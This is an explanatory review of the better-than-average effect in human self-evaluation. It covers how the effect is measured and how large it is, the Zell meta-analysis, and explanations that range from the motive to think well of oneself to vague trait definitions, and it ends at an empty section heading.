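# Why people rate themselves above average: the explanations of the better-than-average effect

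## What the effect is, how it is measured and how large it is

The better-than-average effect, also called illusory superiority or the above-average effect, is the tendency of people, as a group, to rate their present traits and abilities above those of the average peer. It appears for honesty, intelligence, leadership, driving and most other desirable qualities. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1976–77 College Board survey of about a million people taking the SAT, the American university entrance test. In that survey, 60% rated themselves above average in athleticism, 70% in leadership and 85% in getting along with others. Researchers disagree about the cause of the effect, though few doubt that it exists. Some attribute it to a wish to think well of oneself, some to words like "sensitive" that people can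 interpret in different ways, and others to habits of comparison that don't depend on vanity.

The better-than-average effect describes people taken as a group. Any one person who claims to be above average may be right, since about half of any group will be above its median. Only the surplus of favourable answers needs explaining. People still have some idea where they stand. Zell and colleagues cite a synthesis of 22 meta-analyses in which self-ratings of ability correlated at 0.29 with measured performance, so people who rate themselves higher tend to perform somewhat better, even if the ratings as a whole are too high.

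The better-than-average effect is easy to confuse with two related effects. Unrealistic optimism is the belief that good future events are more likely, and bad ones less likely, to happen to oneself than to others. In the Dunning-Kruger effect, people overestimate how their result on a specific test compares with everyone else's, and low scorers overestimate the most.

### Four ways to ask the question

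Researchers have used four methods, and the choice affects the answer.

| Method | Sample question | Sign of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "How honest are you compared with the average student?" | Mean answer above the scale's midpoint |
| Indirect | "How honest are you?" and, separately, "How honest is the average student?" | Mean self-rating above the mean rating of the average student |
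| Forced choice | "Are you above or below average in honesty?" | More than half choose "above" |
| Percentile | "What percentage of students are less honest than you?" | Mean answer above 50 |

For an undesirable trait such as rudeness, people show the effect by rating themselves below average. The effect tends to be larger when people compare themselves with the average person in a single rating (the direct method) than when they rate themselves and the average person separately (the indirect method). This difference matters for theories about how people compare themselves with others.

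The best-known demonstration is Svenson's 1981 study of driving, *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* Svenson told participants that one person in the room was the safest driver and one was the least safe, then asked them to place themselves in one of ten percentile bands for safety. The instructions acknowledged that participants could not know how the others drove. Other participants rated their skill in the same way. Among the Americans, 88% put themselves in the top half for safety and 93% for skill; among the Swedes, 77% and 69% did. The samples were small, with 81 Americans and 80 Swedes divided between the two questions.

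Nearly forty years passed before anyone ran a large, close replication. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, recruited 1,203 American online workers and preregistered the study. Because participants took part online, they compared themselves with drivers in their own state instead of with other people in the room. On a reconstruction of Svenson's ten bands, 93% placed themselves in the top half for safety and 91% for skill. A second version of the scale added an explicit "50% (average)" option, which about 15% of people chose for skill. This lowered the share in the top half for skill to 78%, while the share for safety was 91%. A third version used seven points, with 4 as average, and produced means of 5.50 for safety and 5.28 for skill. The effect therefore appeared in all three formats, although its size varied with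 the format, by as much as 13 percentage points for skill.

Putting such different scales on a common footing requires an effect size. The usual one here is dz, the mean departure from "average" divided by its standard deviation:

dz = (mean rating − midpoint) / standard deviation of the ratings

With the indirect method, the researcher subtracts each person's rating of the average peer from their self-rating and divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences. The seven-point safety ratings in the replication had a mean of 5.50, a midpoint of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.08, so dz = (5.50 − 4) / 1.08 = 1.39. In a forced choice, "above average" counts as 1 and "below average" as 0, so the midpoint is 0.50. If 80% call themselves above average, the standard deviation is √(0.80 × 0.20) = 0.40, and dz = (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 0.75. The College Board figures give a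 dz of about 0.20 for athleticism, 0.44 for leadership and 0.98 for getting along with others. By convention, 0.20 is small, 0.50 medium and 0.80 large.

The size of dz depends on both how far above average people rate themselves and how much they agree on that gap, so a large dz doesn't have to mean that people think themselves far above average. If everyone in a sample claimed to be better than their peers by about the same small amount, the standard deviation would be tiny and dz would be very large.

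### What a majority above average can prove

Most people can be better than average when "average" refers to the mean. If 80 of 100 drivers have no accidents and the other 20 have five each, the mean is one accident per driver, and 80% of drivers have fewer. Real accident records look much like this. *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* (2013) gives data sets in which between about 70% and 90% of drivers are safer than the mean driver.

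Skew of this kind is a fair objection to any question about "the average person", but not to Svenson's result, because his participants ranked themselves and only half of a group can rank in its top half.

Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, raised an objection that does apply to rankings. They argued that most people can place themselves in the top half even if everyone reasons perfectly from the evidence of their own lives. Suppose that half of all drivers are skilled and never crash, while the other half crash with probability 0.4 in their first year. Everyone knows these proportions, but nobody knows at the start which kind of driver they are. After a year, all the skilled drivers and 60% of the unskilled ones have not crashed, so 80% of all drivers have a clean record. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a driver with a clean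 record has a 62.5% chance of being skilled (0.50 / 0.80).

The 80% of drivers who did not crash correctly think they are probably in the better half (62.5% likely), and the 20% who crashed know they are not. Averaged over all drivers, the probability they assign to being in the better half is 0.80 × 62.5% + 0.20 × 0 = 50%, as it should be. Nobody has made a mistake, yet a survey would find a large better-than-average effect.

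People who are unsure of their ability can reasonably rank themselves in more than one way. *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007), an earlier version of the same work, gives the example of a woman guessing her own reaction time. She thinks several values are possible, and she could sensibly place herself in the sixth, seventh or eighth decile of the population, depending on whether she reports her mean, median or most likely value.

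Rational updating can't explain every such result, though, because rational beliefs have to average out to the truth. If a share x of people each give themselves at least a probability q of being in the top y of the population, they contribute at least q × x to the average, so q × x cannot exceed y. This means that at most 60% of a rational population can believe they have an even chance or better of being in the top 30%. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) set this out as a theorem in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* and note that 82.5% of Svenson's Americans placed themselves in the top 30%. (They give this as a figure for skill, but it must be the one for safety, because the median American placement for skill was only in the 61–70% band.) In the replication, 70.7% of those who used Svenson's bands put themselves among the safest 30%, which is also above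 the 60% limit, and 60.7% put themselves among the most skilled 30%, which is barely above it.

Both comparisons assume that a person who ticks a band thinks there is at least a 50% chance that they rank in that band or higher. The replication also assumes that online workers drive about as well as other drivers in their state.

To avoid such assumptions, Benoît and colleagues had people bet. In their first experiment, 129 people recruited through Carnegie Mellon University saw sample questions for an easy quiz of logic and mathematics. They then chose between winning $10 if they scored well enough and winning $10 in a lottery with known odds. Offered a 50% lottery, 74% preferred to bet on finishing in the top half. The ceiling for that bet, meaning the largest share who could choose it if everyone were rational, is 100%. When the lottery's odds rose to 60%, 64% still bet on themselves, against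 a ceiling of 83%. When the bet was on reaching the top 30%, 52% chose it over a 50% lottery, against a ceiling of 60%. All three shares were below their ceilings, so judging by the bets alone, everyone might have been rational.

The quiz scores were evidence against that. If the people who bet on reaching the top 30% had sound beliefs, at least half of them should have reached it. Only 33% did, a shortfall that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time in a rational population.

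The second experiment asked 74 students directly for their probability of finishing in the top half, under a payment rule that made honest answers the most profitable. Their mean answer was 67.2%, when it should have been 50%, or just under 52% with rounding. Most of the excess came from students who had got three or four questions right on a five-question practice quiz. They gave themselves a nearly 70% chance, but only about 40% of them finished in the top half. Of those who had got all five right, 71% finished in the top half, which matched the chance they had given themselves.

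This is decent evidence of real error, but some participants may have bet on themselves because they like to bet on things they control, or to look good, while knowing that the odds were poor. Overstating their chances by 30 percentage points would have cost them only about $3 on average in the first experiment and under 54 cents in the second. In the journal version, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) therefore conclude only that the data rule out rational people "who care only about money". *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) offers some support for this alternative explanation. Participants voted on whether a bonus should depend on a knowledge test or a lottery. Nearly three-quarters chose the test, and their reasons included a liking for control.

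Other attempts at a proper test have had mixed results. *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010) tested whether 1,016 people stayed within the limits of rational updating. Benoît and colleagues count it among the projects that found overconfidence, but they also list two earlier experiments that did not. People with plenty of feedback make a good test case, because the surplus that Benoît and Dubra describe should shrink as people learn what they are really like. Tournament chess players get years of precise, public feedback on their strength, but UCLA Anderson Review reports that they remained overconfident in a 2024 study by Heck, Benjamin, Chabris and Simons.

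Part of the better-than-average effect is probably error, at least on easy tasks. The size of that part is unknown because almost no survey collects the information needed to separate error from reasonable inference.

### How large the effect is

The most thorough estimate of the effect's size comes from a meta-analysis by Zell and colleagues, which pools 124 published articles containing 291 independent samples and 965,307 participants. They included studies in which people rated their current abilities, attributes or traits against an average peer by any of the four methods. They excluded predictions about the future, comparisons with particular individuals, and studies that compared people's estimates of their performance on a specific test with their actual scores. Their average therefore measures the apparent effect, and the argument from rational updating applies to it as much as to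 Svenson's finding about drivers.

Five samples supply about 920,000 of those 965,307 people. The other 286 average 158 people each. Zell and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and keeps the largest samples from dominating the result. It gave a dz of 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.84. That is roughly equivalent to 81% of people calling themselves above average on a forced-choice question.

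The narrow interval is for the mean across studies, and individual studies vary a great deal around that mean. The variance of the true effects (tau squared) was 0.29, a standard deviation of about 0.54. By a rough calculation from these figures, which Zell and colleagues did not make themselves, the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 1.8. The low end of that range is a worse-than-average effect, which does occur for hard abilities. Although "people think they are better than average" summarizes the literature well, it is a poor prediction for any given trait, so a good explanation has to account for the spread as well as the mean.

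Zell and colleagues checked in several ways whether journals had inflated the figure by preferring positive results. One test showed a lopsided distribution of effects, but the standard correction for it raised the estimate to 1.16, and the lopsidedness was no longer significant once they removed the five giant samples. They then fitted models in which unfavourable results are less likely to be published. An adjustment estimated from the data gave 0.72. Assuming moderate suppression gave 0.70 if journals favoured results in one direction, and 0.76 if they favoured significant results of either sign. Under the most severe assumption, strong suppression in one direction, the effect fell to 0.50, equivalent to about 72% of people calling themselves above average.

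That last scenario looks rather pessimistic about the overall effect. According to Zell and colleagues, the unpublished data come mostly from classroom demonstrations, which instructors use because they nearly always produce the effect.

The effect is about the same size in student samples (dz = 0.77) as in other samples (dz = 0.78). In seven studies that reported the sexes separately, dz was 0.63 for women and 0.61 for men, and the proportion of women in a sample did not predict the size of the effect.

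The effect did shrink with age, from a predicted 0.88 at age 20 to 0.66 at 45 and 0.44 at 70. The model also predicts 1.01 for five-year-olds, but that figure deserves little weight because only one of the articles studied children. The decline comes from comparing samples with different mean ages, which may have differed in other ways, and it may not hold for any particular skill. In the driving replication, Koppel and colleagues found that older and more experienced drivers rated themselves higher, perhaps because they are better drivers.

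The main limits come from the studies covered. Zell and colleagues included only published articles in English, and 222 of the 291 samples came from the cultural group they label European American, which includes countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia. No newer synthesis seems to have replaced theirs. Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026) still rely on it as the general summary in *On being better than average in values*, which extends the effect to personal values. They used the indirect method with samples from the United States, China, Malaysia and Israel, and found that people think the values they prize matter more to them than to others.

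## The motive to think well of oneself

The most familiar explanation of the better-than-average effect is that people want to think well of themselves and judge accordingly, which psychologists call self-enhancement. In *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments*, Chambers and Windschitl (2004) make this claim testable by stating that the bias serves some goal of the person making the judgment, and that without that goal it would shrink greatly or disappear. More surveys in which people rate themselves highly therefore can't confirm it. Sedikides and Gregg (2008) compare the effect to an empty plate and the motive to an appetite. An empty plate shows that someone has eaten, but people can clear a plate without being hungry. To show that a motive is at work, researchers have to strengthen or weaken it, or find traits and people for which it should be stronger or weaker, and see whether the ratings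 differ as predicted.

Such tests are hard to interpret because a rival theory makes many of the same predictions. According to psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory, people prefer information and company that confirm what they already believe about themselves, flattering or not. Zell and colleagues sketch how this could produce the better-than-average effect. Loving parents give a child a good opinion of itself. The child grows up and chooses friends who share that opinion, most other people are too polite to challenge it, and over the years it becomes a belief in being better than most. The person doesn't need to want to be superior for this to happen. The two theories make different predictions about people with a low opinion of themselves, who should welcome praise if they want to think well of themselves but distrust it if they want confirmation.

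### Alicke's 154 traits

The classic study is Alicke's *Global Self-Evaluation as Determined by the Desirability and Controllability of Trait Adjectives* (1985). Two separate groups first rated adjectives for how desirable each trait is and how much control a person has over it. From these ratings, Alicke picked 154 adjectives covering four levels of desirability, each with high and low control. College students in a third group then rated, on seven-point scales, how well each adjective described themselves and how well it described the average college student.

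The more desirable the trait, the more the students credited themselves with it relative to the average student. Control sharpened the pattern. Among highly desirable traits, students claimed the larger advantage on those that a person can control. Among undesirable traits, they distanced themselves most from the controllable ones and were readier to admit to faults that nobody can help. (Zell and colleagues describe the result for faults the other way round, as a weaker effect for controllable ones, but this is the direction in Alicke's own summary.)

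A motive to think well of oneself would explain both results. The more desirable a trait is, the more people gain from claiming it, and they gain most if they can also take credit for it. If people think they can choose to be considerate but cannot choose to be clever, being considerate reflects better on them. Similarly, a fault that someone could have corrected is more embarrassing than one they were born with. Alicke argued that it is useful for people to see their strengths as their own doing and their weaknesses as bad luck, because they can then keep a generally favourable self-image despite particular setbacks, such as a low score on a test of social skills.

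The result for desirability nearly restates the better-than-average effect, so any explanation of the effect has to account for it. The result for control is more informative, but it doesn't strictly require a motive either. Someone who tries to be considerate knows how hard they try and sees little of other people's effort. That alone could lead them to rate themselves above others on controllable traits.

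Ziano, Mok and Feldman (2020), in *Replication and Extension of Alicke (1985) Better-Than-Average Effect*, repeated the study with 1,573 American online workers and 149 traits. The effect of desirability on the gap between self-ratings and ratings of others was 0.54, compared with 0.78 in the original, measured as explained variance from 0 to 1. Desirability again mattered more for controllable traits. This finding is more informative about the motive, but the interaction fell from 0.21 to 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.12. The two studies calculated explained variance differently, so the comparison is rough.

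### Superiority as a rule of thumb

Alicke's students gave 308 ratings, two for each of 154 traits. It seems unlikely that they searched their memories of themselves and of other students each time. Alicke and several colleagues proposed that people use a shortcut, the better-than-average heuristic, which Alicke and Govorun reviewed in 2005. A person who reads the word "polite" notices that it is a compliment and answers that they are more polite than average, while for "rude" they answer that they are less rude. They need to know only whether the trait is good. The effect also persists when people make their ratings while busy with another task, which should leave little attention for detailed comparison.

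If people assume that they are better than average, changing their view of the average should also change their view of themselves. Chambers and Windschitl describe two experiments on health and safety risks that found this effect. Rothman, Klein and Weinstein (1996) gave people figures for the average person's risk that were too high, too low or correct. Participants' estimates of their own risk rose and fell with these figures and tended to be slightly lower. Klein and Kunda (1993) told people that others rarely engaged in certain risky behaviours, and those people then reported engaging in the behaviours less often themselves.

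Alicke, Vredenburg and colleagues (2001), in *The “Better Than Myself Effect”*, had people rate themselves and the average person using the same estimates of behaviour. Participants first estimated, for example, how often they behaved cooperatively and how often uncooperatively when they had the chance to do either, then used those estimates to rate how cooperative they were. About six weeks later, the researchers showed them their own estimates again, but said they came from peers, and asked them to use these to rate the average person. Participants rated the average person less favourably than they had rated themselves. For example, someone who estimated that they cooperated 80% of the time might rate themselves as very cooperative, but rate an average person with the same record as only fairly cooperative.

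In another experiment, participants learned that the average person's estimates matched their own, but did not revise their own when given the chance. The gap also appeared when the estimates supposedly came from one randomly selected peer. In a fourth study, people described their own behaviour, then read a peer's similar descriptions, and again rated themselves more favourably.

These experiments show that people don't rate themselves highly only because they remember more of their own good deeds or suppose that others behave worse. They are weaker evidence that people are motivated to think well of themselves. People know why they were uncooperative, and may think they had a good reason, but they don't know the reasons for a stranger's lapses. "I am better than average" could also be a heuristic that people learn from years of kind feedback and apply out of habit, which would persist even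 if they no longer cared about being superior. Zell and colleagues suggest that the heuristic grew out of a need to see oneself as capable and moral, but the experiments don't test that.

The meta-analysis by Zell and colleagues offers some indirect support for the heuristic, because the effect is larger in studies that ask about more traits (p = .002). They suggest that people may think hard about a single trait but use the heuristic when they have dozens to rate.

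Arithmetic may account for part of this. When a study averages each person's ratings over many traits, chance variation cancels out, so the standard deviation falls and dz rises. For example, if people claim a mean advantage of 1 point on every trait, with a standard deviation of 2, dz is 0.50 for each trait. If the ratings of any two traits correlate at 0.3, averaging 20 traits reduces the standard deviation to about 1.16 and raises dz to 0.86, although the mean advantage is still 1 point. The problem doesn't arise in studies that report each trait separately.

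### Whether people believe it

The evidence that Zell and colleagues review suggests that most people who rate themselves above average believe it, and aren't just trying to impress others. Williams and Gilovich (2008) found that people who believe they are above average will bet money on outranking others in an objective test. Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008) offered people money for unbiased estimates of their own performance, but the estimates were still too high. Karpinski (2004) used a reaction-time test, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire, and found that people link positive ideas to themselves faster than to others.

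Both studies that used money concern test performance, where there is a right answer to bet on. Nobody can settle a bet about who is more sincere, so there is less evidence that people believe their ratings on personality traits, which much of this research relies on. People may also bet on themselves for reasons other than confidence, as the experiments of Benoît and colleagues showed. Even if people do believe they are above average, this doesn't favour a motive over other explanations, because someone who simply makes a poor comparison believes the result too.

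### Threats to self-esteem

If people rate themselves highly to protect their self-esteem, they should do so more when something threatens it. Chambers and Windschitl's main objection in 2004 was that research had not shown this. Bad moods and anxiety reduced people's unrealistic optimism about their futures, whether researchers measured anxiety as a trait or induced it. Chambers and Windschitl knew of no experiment in which a threat to self-esteem had increased the bias. They allowed that a long-standing motive might shape people's judgments even if passing feelings of threat do not.

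Brown reported such an experiment in 2012, as the fifth study in an article subtitled "Motives (still) matter". According to Zell and colleagues, participants who received negative feedback about their intelligence showed a larger better-than-average effect than those who received none. This result answers the objection as Chambers and Windschitl put it, and is probably the best direct evidence for a motive.

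This is still one experiment, and self-verification can also explain its result. Most people think they are reasonably intelligent, so bad news contradicts their beliefs, and they may look for reasons to keep them. One way to tell the theories apart would be to give the same bad news to people who already think they are unintelligent. Their self-esteem would still need repair, but the news would confirm their beliefs instead of contradicting them.

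A later experiment found the opposite of Brown's result. In *Self-Construal Priming Modulates Self-Evaluation under Social Threat* (2017), 36 Chinese participants rated themselves on personality traits after threatening and after non-threatening feedback. Their above-average effect was smaller after the threat, with a mean of 0.38 against 0.51 (d = 0.44). The researchers also primed participants to think of themselves either as independent individuals or as members of a group. The mean effect was higher with a threat than without after the independent priming (0.56 against 0.41), but lower after the group priming (0.43 against 0.60). It is plausible that people respond to a threat with self-praise in some frames of mind and with modesty in others, but a motive that can push ratings in either direction is much harder to test.

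Researchers have also tested whether satisfying the motive shrinks the effect. In 2012 Guenther and a co-author published a study of self-affirmation, in which people reflect on something they value about themselves. It appeared to show that affirmed participants had less need to feel superior. Retraction Watch's *Paper on “better-than-average effect” retracted for being, well, worse than average* (2013) reports that the two researchers then discovered they had assigned some participants to the wrong condition in the data. After they corrected the error, the key difference was no longer significant, and they asked the journal to retract the article. The corrected result doesn't prove that affirmation has no effect, so the question is open again.

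### Moral traits

If the effect comes from a wish to think well of oneself, it should be especially strong for morality, since few people are content to be bad. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, tested this while accounting for how much less people know about others than about themselves. People who are uncertain about the average person should rate that person close to the middle of the scale. Someone who rates their own honesty at 6 out of 7 and the average person's at 5 might therefore be doing so out of caution rather than vanity.

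Tappin and McKay analysed ratings from 270 American online workers, who rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits and also rated how desirable each trait was. Ten traits concerned morality (such as honest), ten agency (such as hard-working) and ten sociability (such as warm). For each person, Tappin and McKay calculated how steeply the ratings rose with the desirability of the trait. On moral traits, self-ratings rose by 0.76 points for each point of desirability, while ratings of the average person rose by only 0.21.

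Tappin and McKay then estimated how much of that gap is reasonable. Most people are fairly typical, so they can use themselves as evidence about others, but the less typical they are, the more they should discount that evidence. For moral traits, participants' self-ratings tracked the group's average self-ratings with a coefficient of 0.85, so the discount should be small. A person who sees a slope of 0.21 in others should therefore have a slope of about 0.21 / 0.85 = 0.25 for themselves. The actual slope was 0.76, and Tappin and McKay call the difference irrational.

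| Traits | Slope for self | Slope for average person | Justified slope for self | Irrational part | Its correlation with self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Agency | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Sociability | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.25 |

Caution about rating other people could explain the whole gap between self-ratings and ratings of others on sociability, where people differ more and raters should therefore be more cautious. It explains almost none of the gap on morality, where 90% of participants rated themselves higher than their view of others could justify.

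This benchmark treats the average self-rating as the truth about the average person. If everyone exaggerates their own honesty, their lower ratings of other people may be the accurate ones. Tappin and McKay accept that self-ratings may not match real moral character, but they argue that most people's claims to virtue are about equally justified. In their view, it is therefore inconsistent to accept one's own claim and doubt everyone else's.

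A motive to think well of oneself fits the strength of the moral effect, but not the correlations with self-esteem. If people inflate their moral standing to feel good about themselves, those who inflate it most should have higher self-esteem. In this sample, self-esteem correlated with how moral people thought they were (r = .34), but its correlation with the unjustified part of feeling morally superior was practically zero. Tappin and McKay suggest that people may also rate others' morality low out of prudence, because trusting a dishonest stranger may do more harm than doubting an honest one.

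### Strengths and faults

In the 36 samples that reported positive and negative traits separately, the better-than-average effect was larger for positive traits (dz = 0.92) than for negative ones (dz = 0.62). Zell and colleagues infer that people want to exaggerate their strengths more than play down their faults. This is a weak test of the motive, because the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain by saying that people mind their faults more than they prize their strengths.

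Guenther and Alicke (2010) found that people rate the average student more favourably when they compare that student with themselves ("How honest is the average student in comparison to you?") than when they rate the student alone ("How honest is the average student?"). Thinking of themselves seems to move their rating of the average student closer to their self-rating. This shift was smaller for desirable traits than for undesirable ones. Zell and colleagues take this to mean that people resist the shift on traits where being better than others matters to them.

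Self-verification may explain the difference between strengths and faults in another way. People tend to be surer of their positive qualities, and of the qualities they consider important, and they look harder for confirmation of beliefs they are sure of. This would also explain why Brown found a larger effect for traits that people think important. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare traits that people consider equally important but are not equally sure about.

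### Culture

The evidence on culture is more striking but rests on fewer studies. Across the whole meta-analysis by Zell and colleagues, the effect did not differ significantly between cultural groups. But in 11 matched samples, where the same study had tested both groups, the effect was larger for European Americans (dz = 0.98) than for East Asians (dz = 0.40). Three of these studies also separated individualistic traits, such as "independent", from collectivistic ones, such as "loyal".

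| Type of trait | European Americans | East Asians |
|---|---|---|
| Individualistic | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Collectivistic | 0.96 | 1.03 |

East Asians thus seem to rate themselves above average as readily as European Americans do when their culture prizes the trait. This supports a universal motive that people satisfy in ways their culture approves, and it counts against the idea that East Asians are more modest about everything. The results for European Americans are less clear. Their effect should be smaller for collectivistic traits, and it was, but the difference was not significant (p = .32). Zell and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from three studies and note that researchers may have left studies without a cultural difference unpublished. Self-verification could also produce these results if people who grow up where loyalty is prized hear more often that they are loyal.

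### Self-esteem

People with higher self-esteem show a larger better-than-average effect. The correlation was .34 across 14 studies with 1,832 participants, and the correlation with life satisfaction was .33 across eight studies. It is less clear whether the motive to think well of oneself predicts this pattern. People with low self-esteem might show the larger effect because they have more to gain from feeling superior, or people with high self-esteem might show it because they work harder to protect a favourable view they already hold. *A newly detected bias in self-evaluation* (2024) notes that psychologists have argued for both. In its own experiments, groups with lower self-esteem tended to show less self-enhancement when they estimated their rank, in line with the meta-analysis.

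Self-verification more clearly predicts the correlation between self-esteem and the better-than-average effect, because people who like themselves should look for evidence that they are good, and people who don't should be less inclined to. The correlation therefore favours self-verification over a general wish to feel superior, but only slightly, because both measures consist largely of self-ratings. People who tend to describe themselves generously will score higher on a self-esteem questionnaire and place themselves further above the average person, whatever their reason.

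## Vague traits and self-chosen definitions

Most people could rate themselves above average on a trait without exaggerating if they disagreed about what the trait means. "Sensitive" can describe someone who comforts friends, someone who loves poetry or someone who takes offence easily. "Punctual" is much less ambiguous, because it means arriving on time. According to the trait-ambiguity explanation, people define a vague word by qualities they have, and then judge everyone, including themselves, by those qualities.

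Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects*, an extract from a 2020 book by the psychologist Don Moore, gives the example of two drivers. Moore's father thought caution mattered most in driving and was very cautious. Moore's son values quick reactions and brakes later than his grandfather would have liked. Each would call himself the better driver and be right by his own definition.

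Suppose that half of all drivers are like the father, scoring 9 out of 10 for caution and 4 for reactions, and the other half are like the son, scoring 4 for caution and 9 for reactions. The mean is 6.5 on both skills. If a researcher asks about either skill alone, half the drivers will say they are above average. If the researcher asks about "driving ability", all of them can truthfully say so, because each has in mind the skill on which they score 9. Asking for a rank, as Svenson did, doesn't prevent this. Only half of a group can be in the top half of a single ranking, but these drivers are ranking themselves on two different skills, so all of them can truthfully place themselves in the top half.

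The more criteria a trait has, the more likely a person is to be above average on at least one of them. If ranks on the criteria are independent, the chance of being in the top half on at least one of k criteria is 1 − 0.5^k, which is 75% for two criteria and 94% for four. People who always judged themselves by their best criterion would, on average, put themselves at the 67th percentile with two criteria and the 80th with four. Someone who is good at one part of driving is probably good at others too, which would lower these figures, but a large effect is possible without any error or vanity.

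The father and son do make a mistake if they expect others to share their standards. In *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) accept that everyone can be above average by their own definition. They add that people commonly use these private definitions to judge others too, and that this can be harmful.

### The 1989 experiments

Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg tested the explanation in four studies, published as *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989). The first two compared traits that cover many kinds of behaviour with traits that cover few. In the first, college students estimated their percentile among students at their university on traits such as "sensitive" and "neat". The more ambiguous the trait, the more self-serving their ratings were. Dunning and colleagues later wrote that people showed "no discernible bias" on clear traits such as punctuality.

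"Sensitive" and "punctual" differ in more than vagueness, so this comparison can't show that vagueness causes the effect. The third study came closer by varying how many criteria people could use to judge themselves. With more criteria, people said that both positive and negative traits described them better.

The result for negative traits suggests that people look for a match between themselves and the word, even when the match is unflattering. With six ways to be sloppy instead of two, most people will find one that fits. But matching alone would lead people to rate themselves as worse than average on vague faults, and they generally don't, so something else, perhaps the motive to think well of oneself, must outweigh it. Matching could still help explain why the better-than-average effect is smaller for faults than for strengths, because it would increase the effect for strengths and reduce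 it for faults.

In the fourth study, some participants listed the evidence and criteria they had in mind before rating themselves, which made no difference to their ratings. Others had to judge themselves by a list someone else had written, and they rated themselves lower. This is the most direct evidence that people's definitions are both personal and favourable to them, but it isn't conclusive, since any unfamiliar list might make it harder for people to think of good examples from their own lives.

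Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the four studies, so the explanation depends heavily on later experiments that tested the same idea in other ways.

### Whether people choose definitions that flatter them

People may define traits in flattering ways without wanting to flatter themselves. Dunning and colleagues point out that drivers in a large city such as Boston face different demands from drivers in the country, so each group learns its own idea of good driving and tries to live up to it. People may also define a trait by the examples they know best, which are often their own. In the five studies in *Idiosyncratic trait definitions* (McElwee and Dunning, 1995), people who rated themselves differently on a trait, such as dominance, also tended to associate different behaviours with it. That difference could come from experience, familiar examples or a wish to look good.

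Earlier work by the psychologist Ziva Kunda had pointed to a motive. In one study, students explained why someone had succeeded at professional school. Only those who hoped to attend one thought that the qualities they shared with that person mattered most. But these students may have been better students, and so had good reason to use themselves as a model.

To remove this problem, Dunning and colleagues assigned the motive at random. In their first experiment, 16 Cornell students expected to play a therapist in front of a group and 16 expected only to watch. All 32 read about "Beth", a successful therapist whose attributes included being tall, the youngest child in her family and a student leader. They rated how much each attribute had helped her and then reported which ones they shared.

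In the second experiment, 24 students took a word-puzzle test and were told it would soon be part of the entrance exams for graduate, law and medical schools. Those given easy puzzles were told they were in the top 15% nationally, and those given hard ones that they were in the bottom 30%. During a supposed break, both groups read about someone who had been married for 25 years. They rated how much that person's attributes, such as being religious or having a mother with a job, had contributed to the marriage.

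The table shows how important participants thought the attributes were, in standard deviations from the average rating.

| Group | Attributes they had | Attributes they lacked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to play the therapist | 0.39 | −0.08 | 0.47 |
| Expected to watch | −0.23 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Failed the test | 0.43 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Passed the test | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.11 |

Only the students who had something at stake, or who were recovering from a failure, thought their own attributes were the ones that led to success.

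These students described themselves after giving their ratings, so they might have adjusted their self-descriptions instead of their theories. The third experiment ruled this out by having 20 students describe themselves a week or two in advance. After passing or failing the same test, they rated imaginary people on leadership, creativity, general likability, and prospects in marriage and as students. Only the students who had failed gave higher ratings to a person with their own traits than to a person with traits they lacked. Neither group showed this preference when the descriptions were based on another participant's traits, so the favoured traits weren't just more attractive in general.

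The three experiments have a sensible design and consistent results, but their samples are tiny. In the second and third, the difference between passing and failing only just reached significance, with test statistics of 4.37 and 4.42 against thresholds of about 4.35 and 4.41 for samples of those sizes. One or two different participants could have made either result nonsignificant.

The results also raise a problem for explaining the ordinary better-than-average effect this way. Students who had just succeeded showed almost no bias in their theories, yet people show a large better-than-average effect in surveys that don't seem threatening. Either people form flattering definitions earlier in life and bring them to the survey, or being asked to compare themselves with others is threatening enough to produce the effect. Liang, Dondeyne and colleagues (2024) suggest the second possibility in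 *Moral vs Agentic Self-Superiority and Self-Esteem*, but only as speculation.

### Motive and vagueness together

Logg, Haran and Moore (2018), in *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*, tested both motivation and vagueness in a series of six experiments. They distinguished claiming to be better than average, which can be true in some sense, from overplacement, which is believing that one ranks higher than one does. A motive to see oneself positively inflated better-than-average ratings, but the bias shrank or disappeared when the researchers made the standard of assessment more specific (Experiment 1) or defined the trait more clearly (Experiments 2 and 3).

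In the next two experiments, they varied how hard it was to have a desirable trait or to solve mathematics and logic problems. Difficulty affected people's self-assessments more consistently than motivation did. In the last experiment, they found that when a trait has no objective standard, people define it differently and each feels superior by their own definition.

On this evidence, the wish to look good and the vagueness of traits are better treated as parts of one explanation than as rival explanations. Wanting to look good affects people's self-ratings less when the question leaves them little room for interpretation. Logg and colleagues conclude that motivation works more through people's choice of definitions than through self-delusion, and that earlier research exaggerated its role by relying on vague traits and measures.

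Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, though. In Behavioral Scientist, Moore writes that inaccurate claims to superior intelligence disappear when people are asked how they did on a particular test compared with the others who took it. But in the quiz experiments he published with Benoît and Dubra, students overestimated their chances of finishing in the top half, even though a score on a logic quiz leaves no room for personal definitions. That quiz was easy, which fits the finding that difficulty matters even when the standard is clear.

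### Personality traits and abilities

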